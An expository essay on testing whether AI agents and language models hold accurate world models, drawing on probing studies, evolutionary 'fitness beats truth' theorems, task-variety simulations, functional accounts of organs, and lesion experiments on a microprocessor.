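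Without detours, the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time. Its training routes averaged about 40 steps, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each step, about a third of journeys would include at least one. With these detours, the share of valid routes fell by 30 percentage points, which suggests that a single detour was often enough to make a route invalid.

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by the directions from the network trained on random wandering. The map included streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. Correct directions with random errors added at the same rate produced a much better map, so random errors don't explain these flaws. Yet this network handled detours well. An incoherent map is therefore a reason to expect failures, but how often they occur depends on the journeys the network has to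 complete.

A low score on the compression test doesn't mean that the network has mistaken where the two routes end. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) kept pairs of routes to the same intersection fixed and moved the destination further away. The compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167, although a probe still found the correct shared intersection in 99.8% of cases. The paper traces part of the failure to errors in keeping track of location. Correcting these raised the compression score from 0.524 to 0.691, and success with detours from 63.1% to 71.9%. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) also improved compression and the handling of detours by changing how the network was trained. The 2024 study was right that legal moves are weak evidence of a coherent map, but its scores don't show a fixed limit on what such networks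 can learn.

### The laws behind the training data

A later study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), tested whether networks apply what they have learned to new tasks. Its method, called an inductive bias probe, is a behavioural test despite its name. The tester first describes the state that the network should have learned, such as the position of every piece on a board, then invents many small tasks whose answers depend only on that state and trains a copy of the network on a few examples of each. If the network has learned the state, it should give matching answers for two games that reach the same board, and often different answers for games that reach different boards. The second check rules out networks that pass the first by always giving the same answer.

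They trained one network to predict the positions of planets, which it did almost perfectly ($R^2$ above 0.9999). They then trained it further to predict the force of gravity and used another program to find a formula that matched its predictions. Newton's law says that the force depends on both masses and the distance between them:

$$F \propto \frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}.$$

For one sample of solar systems, the formula was instead $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which does not include distance. Each of five samples led to a different formula. The researchers also applied the procedure to a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities. The procedure recovered Newton's law every time, so the procedure itself worked.

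Results for the board game Othello suggest that such networks keep what their original training task requires and lose other details, as a value-equivalent model does. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to draw the board, it often got squares wrong, but the incorrect board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. Networks that did better on the inductive bias probe also did better on new tasks about the board, such as judging which player had more pieces.

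*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure on planets to the form of the data. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols and had to learn which symbols stood for nearby positions. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead and added noise during training to make the network more robust. When the network could use the last 100 positions, linear probes recovered the shape of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly ($R^2$ about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When it could use only the last two, the probes recovered the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the orbit's shape less well (about 0.9).

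The older result therefore holds for the network that Vafa and colleagues tested, but not for every network of that type. The network with 100 positions made better predictions, even though its activity represented the force less precisely. Choosing by prediction error alone would have meant picking the network that fits curves over the one that seems to calculate forces.

But Liu and colleagues used linear probes, which showed that the force is readable, not that the network uses it. The force may be readable merely because a planet's acceleration is roughly proportional to $x_{t+1}-2x_t+x_{t-1}$, a weighted sum of three successive positions. Any network that holds the last two positions and an accurate prediction of the next one therefore contains most of what a linear probe needs.

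### Choosing the boundaries of a component

The code of a modular agent determines where its world model begins and ends. In a language model, the tester decides this by choosing the layer, the token, the kind of probe, the labels and the description of the world. Different choices can lead to opposite conclusions. A truth probe from layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B fails on negated sentences, while one from the middle layers passes. Poulis and colleagues found that even an instruction to judge whether a statement is correct changed the direction a probe learned. Ying and colleagues found five mutually orthogonal directions that all distinguished true from false statements well, so there was no single truth component. In Othello, probes give different results depending on whether the tester describes pieces by their colour or by whether they belong to the player whose turn it is.

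Researchers also choose the labels used to train a probe. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model that never encountered Bissau in training may have no belief about where it is. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that a probe trained on the label "false" may then reflect what people know instead of what the model has learned.

A component has to be separately testable or replaceable, so the tester should state before the test where the proposed component is, how to read it and how to change it. The reading should stay accurate on new kinds of cases. Changing the component should affect the model's behaviour as a change in the corresponding belief would, and leave unrelated behaviour unchanged. If the reading is accurate but changing the component has no such effect, the tester has found readable information but has not shown that it works as a component. Two testers may find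 different components in the same model, so every accuracy score should come with a description of the probe that produced it.

Behavioural tests don't require the tester to draw boundaries inside the model. Theorists have proved that, under certain conditions, an observer can extract a world model from a capable agent's choices alone. But these tests still depend on how the tester describes the world. The taxi study also needed a cut-off, so a move counted as possible only if the network gave it a probability above 1%.

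## Does selecting for success alone produce accurate beliefs?

Most of the world models described so far learned from a signal that rewarded accurate predictions. Natural selection provides no such signal. An animal's perceptions affect how many offspring it has only through what the animal does, so selection tests the animal as a whole. Engineers create a similar situation when they train an agent only for success at its tasks. Whether accurate beliefs develop anyway depends mainly on how varied the tasks are.

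### A frog that perceives only good and bad water

*Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) uses an imaginary frog to explain why accurate perception might not evolve. The frog lays its eggs in brackish pools, and the eggs die if the water is too salty or not salty enough. If the frog can have only four sensations of saltiness, it could use them for four bands running in order from fresh to very salty. This representation would be veridical, meaning that it preserves the real structure of what it represents, in this case the order of the salt levels.

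Alternatively, the frog could have one sensation for ideal water, another for water that is slightly too salty or slightly too fresh, and so on. Very salty and very fresh water would then feel the same, because eggs die in both. This frog perceives how good the water is instead of how salty it is. It chooses pools better because it doesn't use any of its four sensations to distinguish between pools that are equally bad.

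Donald Hoffman and colleagues built a general theory on this reasoning, the interface theory of perception. They compare perception to a computer desktop, where two files can appear in the same folder although the computer stores them in unrelated places. They suggest that even space and time may belong to the human interface and have little basis in the world. They supported the theory with simulations in which agents that perceived payoffs drove agents that perceived the world accurately to extinction.

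### The "fitness beats truth" theorem

Prakash, Stephens and colleagues (2017), in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, turned the argument into a theorem. In their model, two kinds of animal compete for territories, and each territory gives them a sensation. Both kinds have the same senses and know how common each state of the world is and how much fitness it provides. They differ only in how they choose. The "truth" strategy works out the most probable state behind each sensation and picks the sensation whose state provides the most fitness. The "fitness-only" strategy averages the fitness of all the states that could have caused each sensation, weighted by their probabilities, and picks the sensation with the highest average.

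The draft illustrates this with three foods.

| Food | How common | Fitness | Chance of causing sensation 1 | Chance of causing sensation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/7 | 20 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| B | 3/7 | 4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| C | 3/7 | 3 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

By Bayes' rule, sensation 1 most probably comes from food B (9 chances in 13) and sensation 2 from food C (9 in 15). The truth strategy compares a fitness of 4 with a fitness of 3 and picks sensation 1. But the average fitness is

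$$\frac{1\times20+9\times4+3\times3}{13}=5 \quad\text{for sensation 1,}\qquad \frac{3\times20+3\times4+9\times3}{15}=6.6 \quad\text{for sensation 2.}$$

Sensation 2 is better because it more often comes from the rare and very nutritious food A, a possibility that the truth strategy ignores.

The theorem covers every possible fitness function and every possible set of prior probabilities. It says that the probability of the fitness-only strategy driving the truth strategy to extinction is at least

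$$\frac{|X|-3}{|X|-1},$$

where $|X|$ is the number of different sensations. This lower limit is 0 with three sensations, 0.5 with five and 0.98 with 101.

No strategy can have a higher expected fitness than one that always picks the option with the highest expected fitness, so that part of the result is certain. The numerical bound is much less secure, because the proof estimates how often the two strategies prefer the same territory by treating their preferences as unrelated. Both preferences depend on the same fitness function and probabilities, so they may often coincide. If each sensation could come from only one state of the world, the two strategies would always agree, however many sensations there were.

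The name "truth" is also misleading, because both strategies start from the same correct probabilities, and the losing strategy then keeps only its best guess. An agent that had perfectly calibrated beliefs and maximised its expected fitness would make the same choices as the winner. The theorem therefore shows that a best guess is a poor substitute for a full set of probabilities. It does not show that accurate probabilities are useless. It also does not show that the winner needs them, since an animal born with the numbers 5 and 6.6 attached to its two sensations would choose equally well without representing any food.

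Prakash, Fields and colleagues (2020), in *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness*, argue against veridical perception more directly, by counting payoff functions. Many payoffs rise and then fall. People can live only where oxygen makes up roughly 19.5% to 23.5% of the air, for example, so a sense tuned to survival would not preserve the order from less oxygen to more. With $n$ states of the world and $m$ possible payoffs, there are $m^n-(m-1)^n$ payoff functions that reach the maximum payoff somewhere. At most

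$$2\binom{n+m-2}{m-1}$$

of them preserve the order of the states or exactly reverse it. With five states and five payoffs, that is about 7% of the functions. With ten of each, it is about 0.0015%. The paper proves similar results for three other structures, including one involved in perceiving rotation, and concludes that natural selection almost surely makes perception of all four non-veridical.

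### Many tasks and one way of seeing

A frog also has to eat, and in Berke and colleagues' example, the most nutritious fly larvae live in fresh water. If fresh and very salty water feel the same to the frog, it can't tell where to hunt.

The frog could manage if its sensations changed whenever it got hungry, but Berke and colleagues argue that human perception doesn't work like that. In a well-known illusion, two equal lines look different in length even after the viewer has measured them. Psychologists call perception cognitively impenetrable if a person's goals and beliefs can't alter it. Berke and colleagues' argument requires human perception to be impenetrable, which remains controversial.

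Berke and colleagues tested the argument by simulating evolution, using a set-up adapted from the interface theorists. The world contains 11 quantities of a resource, and an agent sees each quantity as either red or green. Its perception counts as veridical if a single cutoff separates the red quantities from the green ones, as when 1 to 5 look red and 6 to 11 look green. A payoff function gives each quantity a value. The researchers excluded functions that only rise or only fall, because veridical perception wins trivially under them.

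Each agent made 100 choices per generation. For each choice, it knew which payoff function applied, worked out whether red or green had the higher expected payoff, and picked a resource of that colour. It could not change which quantities looked red. Agents with higher total payoffs left more offspring, which inherited their parent's colours with rare random changes. A population of 1,000 agents evolved for 1,500 generations, and the researchers ran 1,000 such simulations for each number of payoff functions.

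| Number of payoff functions | Simulations in which veridical perception dominated |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 200 | more than half |
| 2,000 | 97% |

About 99% of the possible ways to colour the 11 quantities are not veridical, so neither the starting populations nor the random changes favoured veridical colourings. The 8% that were veridical with a single payoff function were largely accidents. They tended to occur when the best quantities lay near one end of the scale, so that separating good from bad also separated high from low.

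The researchers drew the hundreds of payoff functions at random, and many were alike. In another experiment they used only two, which were enough for veridical perception to dominate when they were very different. It dominated in about 10% of simulations when the two functions were almost identical, in 91% when they overlapped by about half, and in all of them when they overlapped by about a tenth.

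"Veridical" is a modest standard here, because even very coarse perception can meet it. An agent that sees 1 to 5 as red and 6 to 11 as green keeps the values in order but can't tell 1 from 5. Berke and colleagues expect a different result for an agent that perceives more dimensions than it has tasks, because each dimension could then specialise in one task. They suggest the interface theory may be right about a dung beetle, which perhaps has only one use for its ball of dung.

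### Why both results can hold

The theorem compares two ways of choosing with the senses held fixed. In the simulations, the senses evolve and every agent chooses the same way, by picking the colour with the higher expected payoff. That is the fitness-only strategy, so veridical perception won among agents that all followed the strategy the theorem favours.

The interface theorists' earlier simulations did compare kinds of perception, but with only one task, or payoff function, at a time. Berke and colleagues got much the same result when they also used one at a time, so the disagreement here comes from the number of tasks.

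The theorem's defenders had considered changing needs before these simulations appeared. In their 2017 draft, Prakash and colleagues reply that both strategies face the same fitness function at any given moment, so the theorem applies at every moment. This is correct about strategies for choosing, but it doesn't show which fixed senses serve an animal best as its needs change. Hoffman and Singh had raised that question in 2012. They saw no principled reason why serving more fitness functions should make perception more accurate, and left the question open pending detailed models.

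In *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness*, Prakash and colleagues also answer the objection that their count arbitrarily treats all payoff functions as equally likely. They say equal weights are the standard unbiased choice, and anyone who prefers other weights must explain why natural selection would dictate them. Berke and colleagues provide the basis for such an explanation. In most of the functions counted, neighbouring quantities have unrelated payoffs. If real payoffs were like that, perceiving the quantity would be useless and no sense for it would evolve. However, this doesn't show that selection for a single task would favour veridical perception, since a smooth payoff function can still rise and then fall, as it does for the frog's eggs.

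Another objection is that many payoff functions nearly preserve the real order, so perception should be at least nearly accurate. Prakash and colleagues answer that such functions also nearly preserve countless structures that don't exist in the world. This reply is strong for a single task but weaker for many, because a false structure that suits one payoff function will often not suit the next. But if payoffs change smoothly with the real quantity, the real order is relevant to all of them.

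Changing needs also cause problems within a single task. Anderson pointed out in 2015 that an animal perceiving only payoffs can tell that something is wrong but not how to correct it. A frog in bad water would not know whether to look for saltier or fresher water.

### Which distinctions an agent needs

In March 2026, Dalla Riva, in *Between Interface and Truth*, worked out exactly which distinctions matter when an agent uses the same perceptions for many tasks. A task $f$ gives each state of the world a value, which the agent has to estimate from what it perceives. The task distance between two states is the average squared difference between their values over the whole mix of tasks:

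$$\sigma^2(w_1,w_2)=\mathbb{E}_{f}\big[(f(w_1)-f(w_2))^2\big].$$

Merging two states, or perceiving them as the same, makes some of the agent's estimates worse if the distance between them is above zero, and loses nothing if it is zero. An agent therefore has no avoidable error exactly when it merges only states with zero distance between them. Dalla Riva calls this ecological veridicality. The frog is a small example, with equally common pools.

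| Pool | Value for laying eggs | Value for hunting |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 0 | 1 |
| Brackish | 1 | 0 |
| Salty | 0 | 0 |

A frog that only lays eggs can treat fresh and salty pools alike, and one that only hunts can treat brackish and salty pools alike. A frog that does both needs three different sensations. If it has only two, which pools should share a sensation depends on how often it does each task. Suppose two thirds of its tasks are hunting, and the distance between two pools is the share of tasks in which they need different treatment. The distance is then 1 between fresh and brackish pools, 2/3 between fresh and salty ones, and 1/3 between brackish and salty ones. The frog should therefore use the same sensation for brackish and salty pools, and accept some mistakes in laying eggs.

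A new task can make another distinction necessary, but it never makes an old one unnecessary as long as the old tasks continue. New value functions have the same effect in value equivalence. The number of tasks at any one time may matter less than the variety met over many generations. Dalla Riva adapted Berke and colleagues' set-up so that every generation met newly drawn tasks. Populations with one task per generation, which still met a wide variety over many generations, ended with about the same average error as populations with 1,000 tasks per generation.

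The theorem describes the best set of perceptions, but Dalla Riva proves that a population approaches that set only if the available mutations lead there. With too few sensations, even the best set merges some states that matter.

Good performance is also weak evidence of accurate perception. Dalla Riva simulated populations with 11 states and 11 possible percepts under six mixes of tasks. The mix that separated every pair of states most clearly led to the most accurate perception, with about 65% of agents telling all 11 states apart. Yet this population performed worst, with the highest average error on its tasks. Under the mixes that barely separated some states, almost no agents told all 11 apart, but their errors were smaller because merging those states added very little error.

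### Extracting a world model from an agent's choices

A theorem about AI agents links success and accuracy more closely. In *General Agents Contain World Models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have a predictive model of its environment. They also show how an observer can recover that model from the agent's choices alone. The proof doesn't depend on how the agent learned, so it applies to agents trained only for success.

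The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, all visible to the agent. The agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other. Each action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ with a fixed probability $P$. A goal is either a sequence of things to bring about, such as reaching a room and then pressing a button, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of steps in the longest sequence. For every goal of depth up to $n$, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable chance, so an optimal agent has $\delta=0$.

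To estimate $P$, the observer gives the agent a goal that works like a bet. The agent has to try action $a$ in state $s$ a total of $N$ times. Its first action, taken before the tries begin, commits it to one of two outcomes, either that at most $k$ of the tries will lead to $s'$ or that more than $k$ will. It meets the goal if the outcome it chose occurs. The observer repeats this with different values of $k$ and notes where the agent changes its choice. If there are 100 tries and the agent switches at about $k=30$, the observer estimates $P$ at about 0.3. The observer needs to see only the agent's first action each time, not its internal workings or the results of the tries.

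This works because a competent agent can't often make hopeless bets. The number of tries that lead to $s'$ is $NP$ on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{NP(1-P)}$. If $k$ is several standard deviations away from that average, one of the two outcomes is very unlikely, and an agent that chose it would fail far more often than $\delta$ allows. Each try adds two steps to the goal and the commitment adds one, so $n=2N+1$. The estimate $\hat P$ then satisfies

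$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a true probability of 0.3 and a perfect agent, the error is at most 0.20 at a goal depth of 11, 0.065 at depth 101 and 0.020 at depth 1,001. If the agent achieves only half the best possible success rate at depth 101, the limit rises to 0.092. Longer goals therefore lower the limit much more than greater competence does. Richens and colleagues also prove that the method fails for agents that pursue only one-step goals, because such an agent needs to know which action is best but not how likely each result is.

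The theorem's result depends heavily on the choice of goals. Goals like the bet are in effect questions about how often something happens, so an agent that can meet all of them has to be a good forecaster. The earlier choice between a route and an alternative that could have any chance of success also required good forecasting. A robot that is competent only at household chores may never face such goals, in which case the theorem doesn't apply to it.

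Real agents rarely meet the other conditions either. A robot with a camera doesn't see the full state of its surroundings, and most agents fail completely at some goals. In a small simulated environment, Richens and colleagues still recovered fairly accurate models from agents that failed at some goals, which suggests that good average performance may be enough to produce a fairly accurate model.

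The limit is also loose for rare events. With a true probability of 0.001 and a depth of 101, the error can be as large as 0.0045. An agent could treat an accident this rare as impossible, or as five times as likely as it is, and still count as perfectly competent at that depth.

### What language models need to tell apart

Language models begin with a different kind of training, which rewards correct predictions of the next token. In *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, Dalla Riva (2026) applies task distance to these models. Each context in the training data is a task because the model has to predict what comes next, and the right prediction may depend on the state of the world that the text describes.

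Let $W$ be that state, $C$ the context and $Y$ the next token. $X$ is the model's encoding of the state, which may merge several states into one. The lowest prediction loss the model can achieve is

$$H(Y\mid C,W)+I(Y;W\mid C,X).$$

The first term is the uncertainty about the next token that remains even given the exact state. The second is the excess loss, which measures how much the model's predictions would improve if they were based on the exact state. It is zero exactly when the model merges only states that lead to the same next-token probabilities in the training contexts.

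Suppose a model learns about two equally common mushrooms, one edible and one deadly. The training texts are the same for both except in one context in 1,000, where the next word is "safe" for one and "deadly" for the other. A model that doesn't distinguish the mushrooms can at best give each word a probability of one half in that context, which adds 0.693 to its loss there. Averaged over all contexts, the increase is only about 0.0007. If that context never appears in training, failing to distinguish the mushrooms doesn't increase the training loss at all. But someone who uses the model only to ask which mushrooms are safe puts it in that context every time, so the average increase becomes 0.693.

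The theory predicts this failure when deployment requires finer distinctions than training did. As with value equivalence, one cannot foresee the failure from the training loss.

A model may also lose distinctions that do appear in training, if training favours simple encodings. Dalla Riva represents this with a penalty $\beta$ for each unit of information in the encoding. Separating the mushrooms reduces the loss by $0.001\times0.693$ and adds $0.693$ units of information, so it lowers the total, including the penalty, only if $\beta$ is below 0.001. As $\beta$ rises, the model first loses the distinctions that reduce the loss least per unit of information. The theorem doesn't show that ordinary training imposes such a penalty, or how large it would be.

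Dalla Riva tested these ideas on very small language models. Models trained on English, French and German made worse predictions on Italian and Finnish, and the worst on the Voynich manuscript, which nobody has deciphered. Their predictions also differed more from one another on the unfamiliar texts. This fits the theory, but almost any theory would lead people to expect worse predictions in unfamiliar languages.

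An experiment with computer code is more informative. In the programming language Lisp, every opening bracket needs a closing one. Dalla Riva varied the share of the training code that contained brackets, then measured how much better each model predicted real code than code with its brackets shuffled. The advantage was practically zero (−0.002) when none of the training code contained brackets, 0.46 when a tenth of it did, and 0.78 when all of it did. The models became sensitive to whether brackets were balanced without any labels, by predicting code in which balance mattered.

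Adding the right training data can therefore teach a model a distinction it lacks. A prompt is more limited because it can't separate two states that a model with fixed weights treats identically in every context. In the mushroom example, a prompt that says which mushroom is deadly can help if the model recognises the two names as different.

The theorem describes the best achievable loss, which real training may not reach. Dalla Riva also notes that a model can distinguish all the relevant states and still give misleading answers.

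### From training goal to mechanism

In all these results, the variety of tasks determines which truths are worth tracking. A frog that only lays eggs has no use for the difference between fresh and salty water, and tracking a difference that never affects the training text doesn't help a language model. Once a task depends on such a difference, ignoring it leads to fewer offspring, less reward or a higher prediction loss.

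Berke and colleagues' simulations support a point that Herrmann and Levinstein make about belief in language models, that a system's training goal does not determine how it succeeds. Selection acted only on payoffs, yet with enough varied tasks, nearly every population ended up with orderly perception. Language models could therefore track the truth even though engineers train them only to predict text, just as animals can even though natural selection rewards only reproduction. But success doesn't guarantee accurate beliefs, since in most of the simulations with one payoff function, successful agents had scrambled perception.

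Two agents can make identical choices by different means. In the earlier example of an animal with two sensations, one version of the animal might store the probability and fitness of each food and use them to calculate an average fitness of 5 for sensation 1 and 6.6 for sensation 2. Another version might store only those two averages. Both always pick sensation 2. Then food A loses all its value, and both animals learn of it. The first recalculates, gets about 3.5 for sensation 1 and 2.6 for sensation 2, and switches to sensation 1. The second can't work out how its averages should change, so it keeps picking sensation 2 until experience corrects them. An end-to-end test reveals the difference only if it includes a change like this.

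The theorem of Richens and colleagues requires competence at so many goals that an agent could not meet the requirement by storing two numbers. But an agent could meet it with an enormous table listing the right action for every goal and every history. An observer could extract accurate probabilities from that table even though no part of the agent calculates them. The theorem therefore shows that a sufficiently general agent's behaviour contains accurate information about its environment, but not that the agent has a world model as a separate component.

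## How far do analogies with organs and organisms carry?

Analogies with organs can support opposite conclusions about how to judge the parts of an AI agent. A heart has a job of its own, and a doctor can measure how well it pumps. By the same reasoning, engineers should judge a world model by how well it predicts. But natural selection acts on whole animals, and organs exist only because they helped those animals reproduce, which suggests that only the success of the whole agent should count.

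### The heart in an essay on AI

*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) describes human intelligence as a system of many interdependent parts, each with a specialised job, and uses the heart as an analogy. The heart's job is to supply the body with oxygen, not to run down prey, although nobody could run without one. A person who lost their heart would stop functioning altogether, rather than become a less efficient human.

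Yudkowsky was arguing against the search for a single principle behind intelligence, not proposing a way to test world models. But his example also shows how little an end-to-end score can reveal about what a part does. Removing either the heart or the lungs reduces an animal's hunting success to zero, even though the heart moves blood and the lungs take in oxygen.

The same essay also supports the opposite conclusion. Yudkowsky writes that a match between patterns in the mind and the outside world has no evolutionary value in itself. The essay describes four increasingly demanding tests of a mental model: whether it matches what the senses detect, predicts what they will detect next, is good enough for choosing between actions, and is good enough for working backwards from a goal to the actions that would achieve it. But a model can do well on a harder test and badly on an easier one, as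 Model 2 did in the example with two routes.

A heart is an imperfect analogy for a world model because what counts as good pumping depends on the body. A heart that always beat at its maximum rate would move more blood, but a resting animal would gain nothing from it. A forecast of 0.60, by contrast, is correct if the true probability is 0.60, whoever uses it, so a world model has a clearer standard of its own than a heart does. The agent's needs determine only which predictions matter and how much.

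Physiologists have swapped organs much as engineers swap components. Hufnagel, Freis and colleagues (1955), in *Effects of Varying the Output of a Mechanical Left Ventricle*, replaced dogs' left ventricle, the chamber that pumps blood to the body, with a machine. They could set the machine's rate and the volume of each stroke independently, and so study how the rest of the circulation responded to controlled changes in output. The experiment needed separate measurements of the organ's output and the body's response.

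### What makes something the job of a part

Philosophers have two main explanations of why pumping blood is a heart's function but the thumping noise it makes isn't.

On the selected-effect account, a part's function depends on its history. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996), Larry Wright proposed in the 1970s that a thing has the function Z if it is there because it does Z, and Z results from its being there. Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) defends a related definition based on copying. Hearts have the function of pumping because earlier hearts pumped, which helped the genes for hearts to spread. A diseased heart that can't pump still has this function but fails to perform it. Millikan accepts the odd consequence that if an exact double of a living person formed by pure chance, its heart would have no function,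 because it would have no history.

On the causal-role account, a part's function does not depend on its history. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, argues that a part's function is whatever it does that helps explain an ability of the larger system. On an assembly line, each worker's function is the task that helps explain how the line makes its product. The heart functions as a pump relative to an explanation of how the circulation carries food, oxygen and waste. The part doesn't have to be indispensable. A person's left kidney has the function of removing waste from the blood, even though the right one could do the job alone. In the earlier example of two location sensors, each sensor has the function of locating the agent, even though removing either one did not make the agent perform worse.

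However, Cummins's account doesn't allow for malfunction, because it implies that a heart that can't pump lacks the function of pumping. Millikan also objects that the account gives functions to things without a purpose, such as clouds, which would have the function of producing rain in the water cycle.

An engineer applying the selected-effect account would judge a component by asking how it came to be. If engineers trained a world model to predict the next observation, prediction is its function, and a version that predicts badly is failing at that function. MuZero's training didn't reward its model for reproducing the board, so a model that can't reproduce the board isn't failing at its function.

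The causal-role account would have the engineer ask how the agent works now. A planner that picks the better of two routes uses only the order of the predictions, so Model 2 does its job as long as only Routes A and B are open. The unused number in the umbrella program has no function in producing the advice, even though a probe can read the weather from it perfectly.

Both accounts undermine the argument that, because selection acts only on wholes, only the whole can be judged. On Millikan's account, hearts have the function of pumping because selection favoured animals whose hearts pumped, so selection of whole animals provides a standard for judging their parts.

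A component's history can include more than one kind of selection. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) illustrates this with two household products. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, but its makers redesigned it as a toy, with colours and moulds, so its function changed. Many people use WD-40 as a lubricant, but the company developed it to displace water and seems never to have improved it for lubricating, so its function stayed the same. Grzankowski and colleagues argue that language models are like Play-Doh, because developers first train them to predict text and then train them further to answer questions and give advice.

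The same reasoning applies to world models. If engineers install a predictor in an agent without changing it, its function is still to predict. If they then train it further on the agent's success, it gains a new function, and a small loss of accuracy may be an acceptable trade-off rather than a fault.

According to the encyclopedia, some philosophers accept both accounts, using one to explain why a trait exists and the other to explain how it contributes to what the organism can do. But neither account determines how much the whole would improve if a part did its job better, so that has to be measured.

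### Arnold's two links

Biologists have a method for connecting a part to the success of the whole. Arnold (1983), in *Morphology, Performance and Fitness*, proposes measuring two effects separately. The first is the effect of a trait on performance, meaning how well the animal does something that matters in its life. The second is the effect of performance on fitness, roughly the number of surviving offspring.

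Arnold's main example is how snakes swallow large prey. In the laboratory, a researcher measures several bones of the head and jaw in each snake, then finds the largest prey it can swallow. The researcher marks the snakes, releases them and later recaptures them to estimate how well they survived and reproduced. The laboratory work gives the performance gradient, which is the change in performance for each extra unit of a trait, with other traits held constant. The fieldwork gives the fitness gradient, which is the change in relative fitness for each extra unit of performance. Multiplying them gives the selection gradient, the strength of selection on the trait. If trait $z$ affects two kinds of performance, $f_1$ and $f_2$, the effects on relative fitness $w$ add up:

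$$\beta_{w,z}=\beta_{f_1,z}\,\beta_{w,f_1}+\beta_{f_2,z}\,\beta_{w,f_2}.$$

Suppose that lengthening bone A by 1 mm lets a snake swallow prey 4 mm larger in circumference, and lengthening bone B by 1 mm lets it swallow prey 2 mm larger. Each extra millimetre of circumference raises relative fitness by 0.02. But lengthening bone A by 1 mm also slows the snake's strike by 0.1 metres per second, and each metre per second of lost speed lowers relative fitness by 0.6.

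| Bone lengthened by 1 mm | Effect through swallowing | Effect through striking | Total effect on fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 × 0.02 = 0.08 | −0.1 × 0.6 = −0.06 | 0.02 |
| B | 2 × 0.02 = 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |

If these bones affected only swallowing, we could tell from the laboratory results that selection on bone A was twice as strong as on bone B, without knowing that each millimetre of prey was worth 0.02. When we include striking, selection favours bone B more. Arnold warns that a set of traits probably seldom affects only one kind of performance.

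The same arithmetic works for an agent. Suppose a larger world model reduces the average prediction error by 2 cm, and each centimetre of improvement raises task success by 3 percentage points, for a gain of 6 points. But the larger model is also slower, so the planner compares 50 fewer plans before each move. If success falls by 1.6 points for every 10 plans lost, that removes 8 points, and the agent does 2 points worse overall. A standalone test would correctly rate the larger model as more accurate, even though an end-to-end test would correctly show that the agent had become worse. Measuring the links separately also helps engineers see what to fix, since a faster computer might let them keep the 6 points without losing the 8.

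The comparison isn't exact, because Arnold's laboratory test uses a whole snake, not an isolated bone. A closer equivalent for an agent might be a short task that depends heavily on prediction, such as catching a ball. But the need to measure both links is the same. Franklin and Morrissey likewise conclude that biologists can infer selection from performance only if they also measure how performance relates to fitness.

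A trait can also affect fitness in ways that the performance test misses. *Predator mediated selection and the impact of developmental stage on viability* considers several ways body shape might affect the survival of wood frog tadpoles. Shape may matter because it changes swimming speed, but the tail might also lure predators. Measuring only swimming speed would miss that effect. A test of a world model's predictions would likewise miss any side benefits, such as the help with learning that He and colleagues suspected in MuZero.

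The method also estimates slopes, which can change. Kingsolver and Schemske (1991) point out that path analysis, the statistical technique behind Arnold's multiplication, assumes straight-line relationships, though Arnold later extended the scheme to curved ones. For the agent on the grid, only larger errors did harm, so an engineer who measured the slope only among small errors would wrongly conclude that accuracy didn't matter.

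Arnold advises researchers to test a random sample of animals before selection has acted, for instance newborn snakes, and to include the unhealthy ones. If the poorest swallowers have already died, the survivors may give a false picture of how much swallowing matters. This advice is useful for comparing AI models too, because published models have also been through selection. Selection may be why the eight driving planners in the earlier comparison hardly differed at avoiding collisions.

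In 1983 Arnold knew of no study that had measured both links. Matthews (2023) reports that studies of the whole chain, from genes through body and performance to fitness, are still rare and limited to functionally simple systems. Engineers have a much easier task than biologists because they can run the same agent thousands of times.

### Removing transistors and genes

Arnold notes that removing a part to find out what it contributes doesn't measure the effect of the differences that actually occur among animals. Removing a snake's jawbone shows that the bone is necessary, but not what difference an extra millimetre would make. Removal can also mislead us about what the part does.

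Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested the methods of neuroscience on a system that engineers already understand completely. They used a simulation of the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers with 3,510 transistors, running the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start.

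Disabling any one of 1,565 of the processor's transistors had no effect, while disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling any one of the other 385 stopped only one or two. A neuroscientist who knew nothing about processors might conclude that some of these 385 were "Donkey Kong transistors". Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading", because no transistor is specialised for a game. Each helps to carry out a simple operation, such as adding two numbers, and disabling it stops any game that needs that operation.

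The experiment shows that a part can be necessary for a task without having that task as its job. The results also depend on which tasks the tester chose. A fourth game might need some of the 1,565 transistors that seemed useless, and might run without some that seemed specific to Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording suggest that the results would have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single mathematical operation. Someone who disables part of an AI agent could similarly use tasks that depend on one ability at a time.

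These problems are less serious when engineers remove a whole world model from a modular agent, because they already know its inputs and outputs. A tester who disables a few patterns of activity in a language model may not know what those patterns do, which makes the problems more serious. Jonas and Kording accept that removing something larger, such as the entire graphics chip, might show roughly where functions are located, but they don't count this as understanding how the system works.

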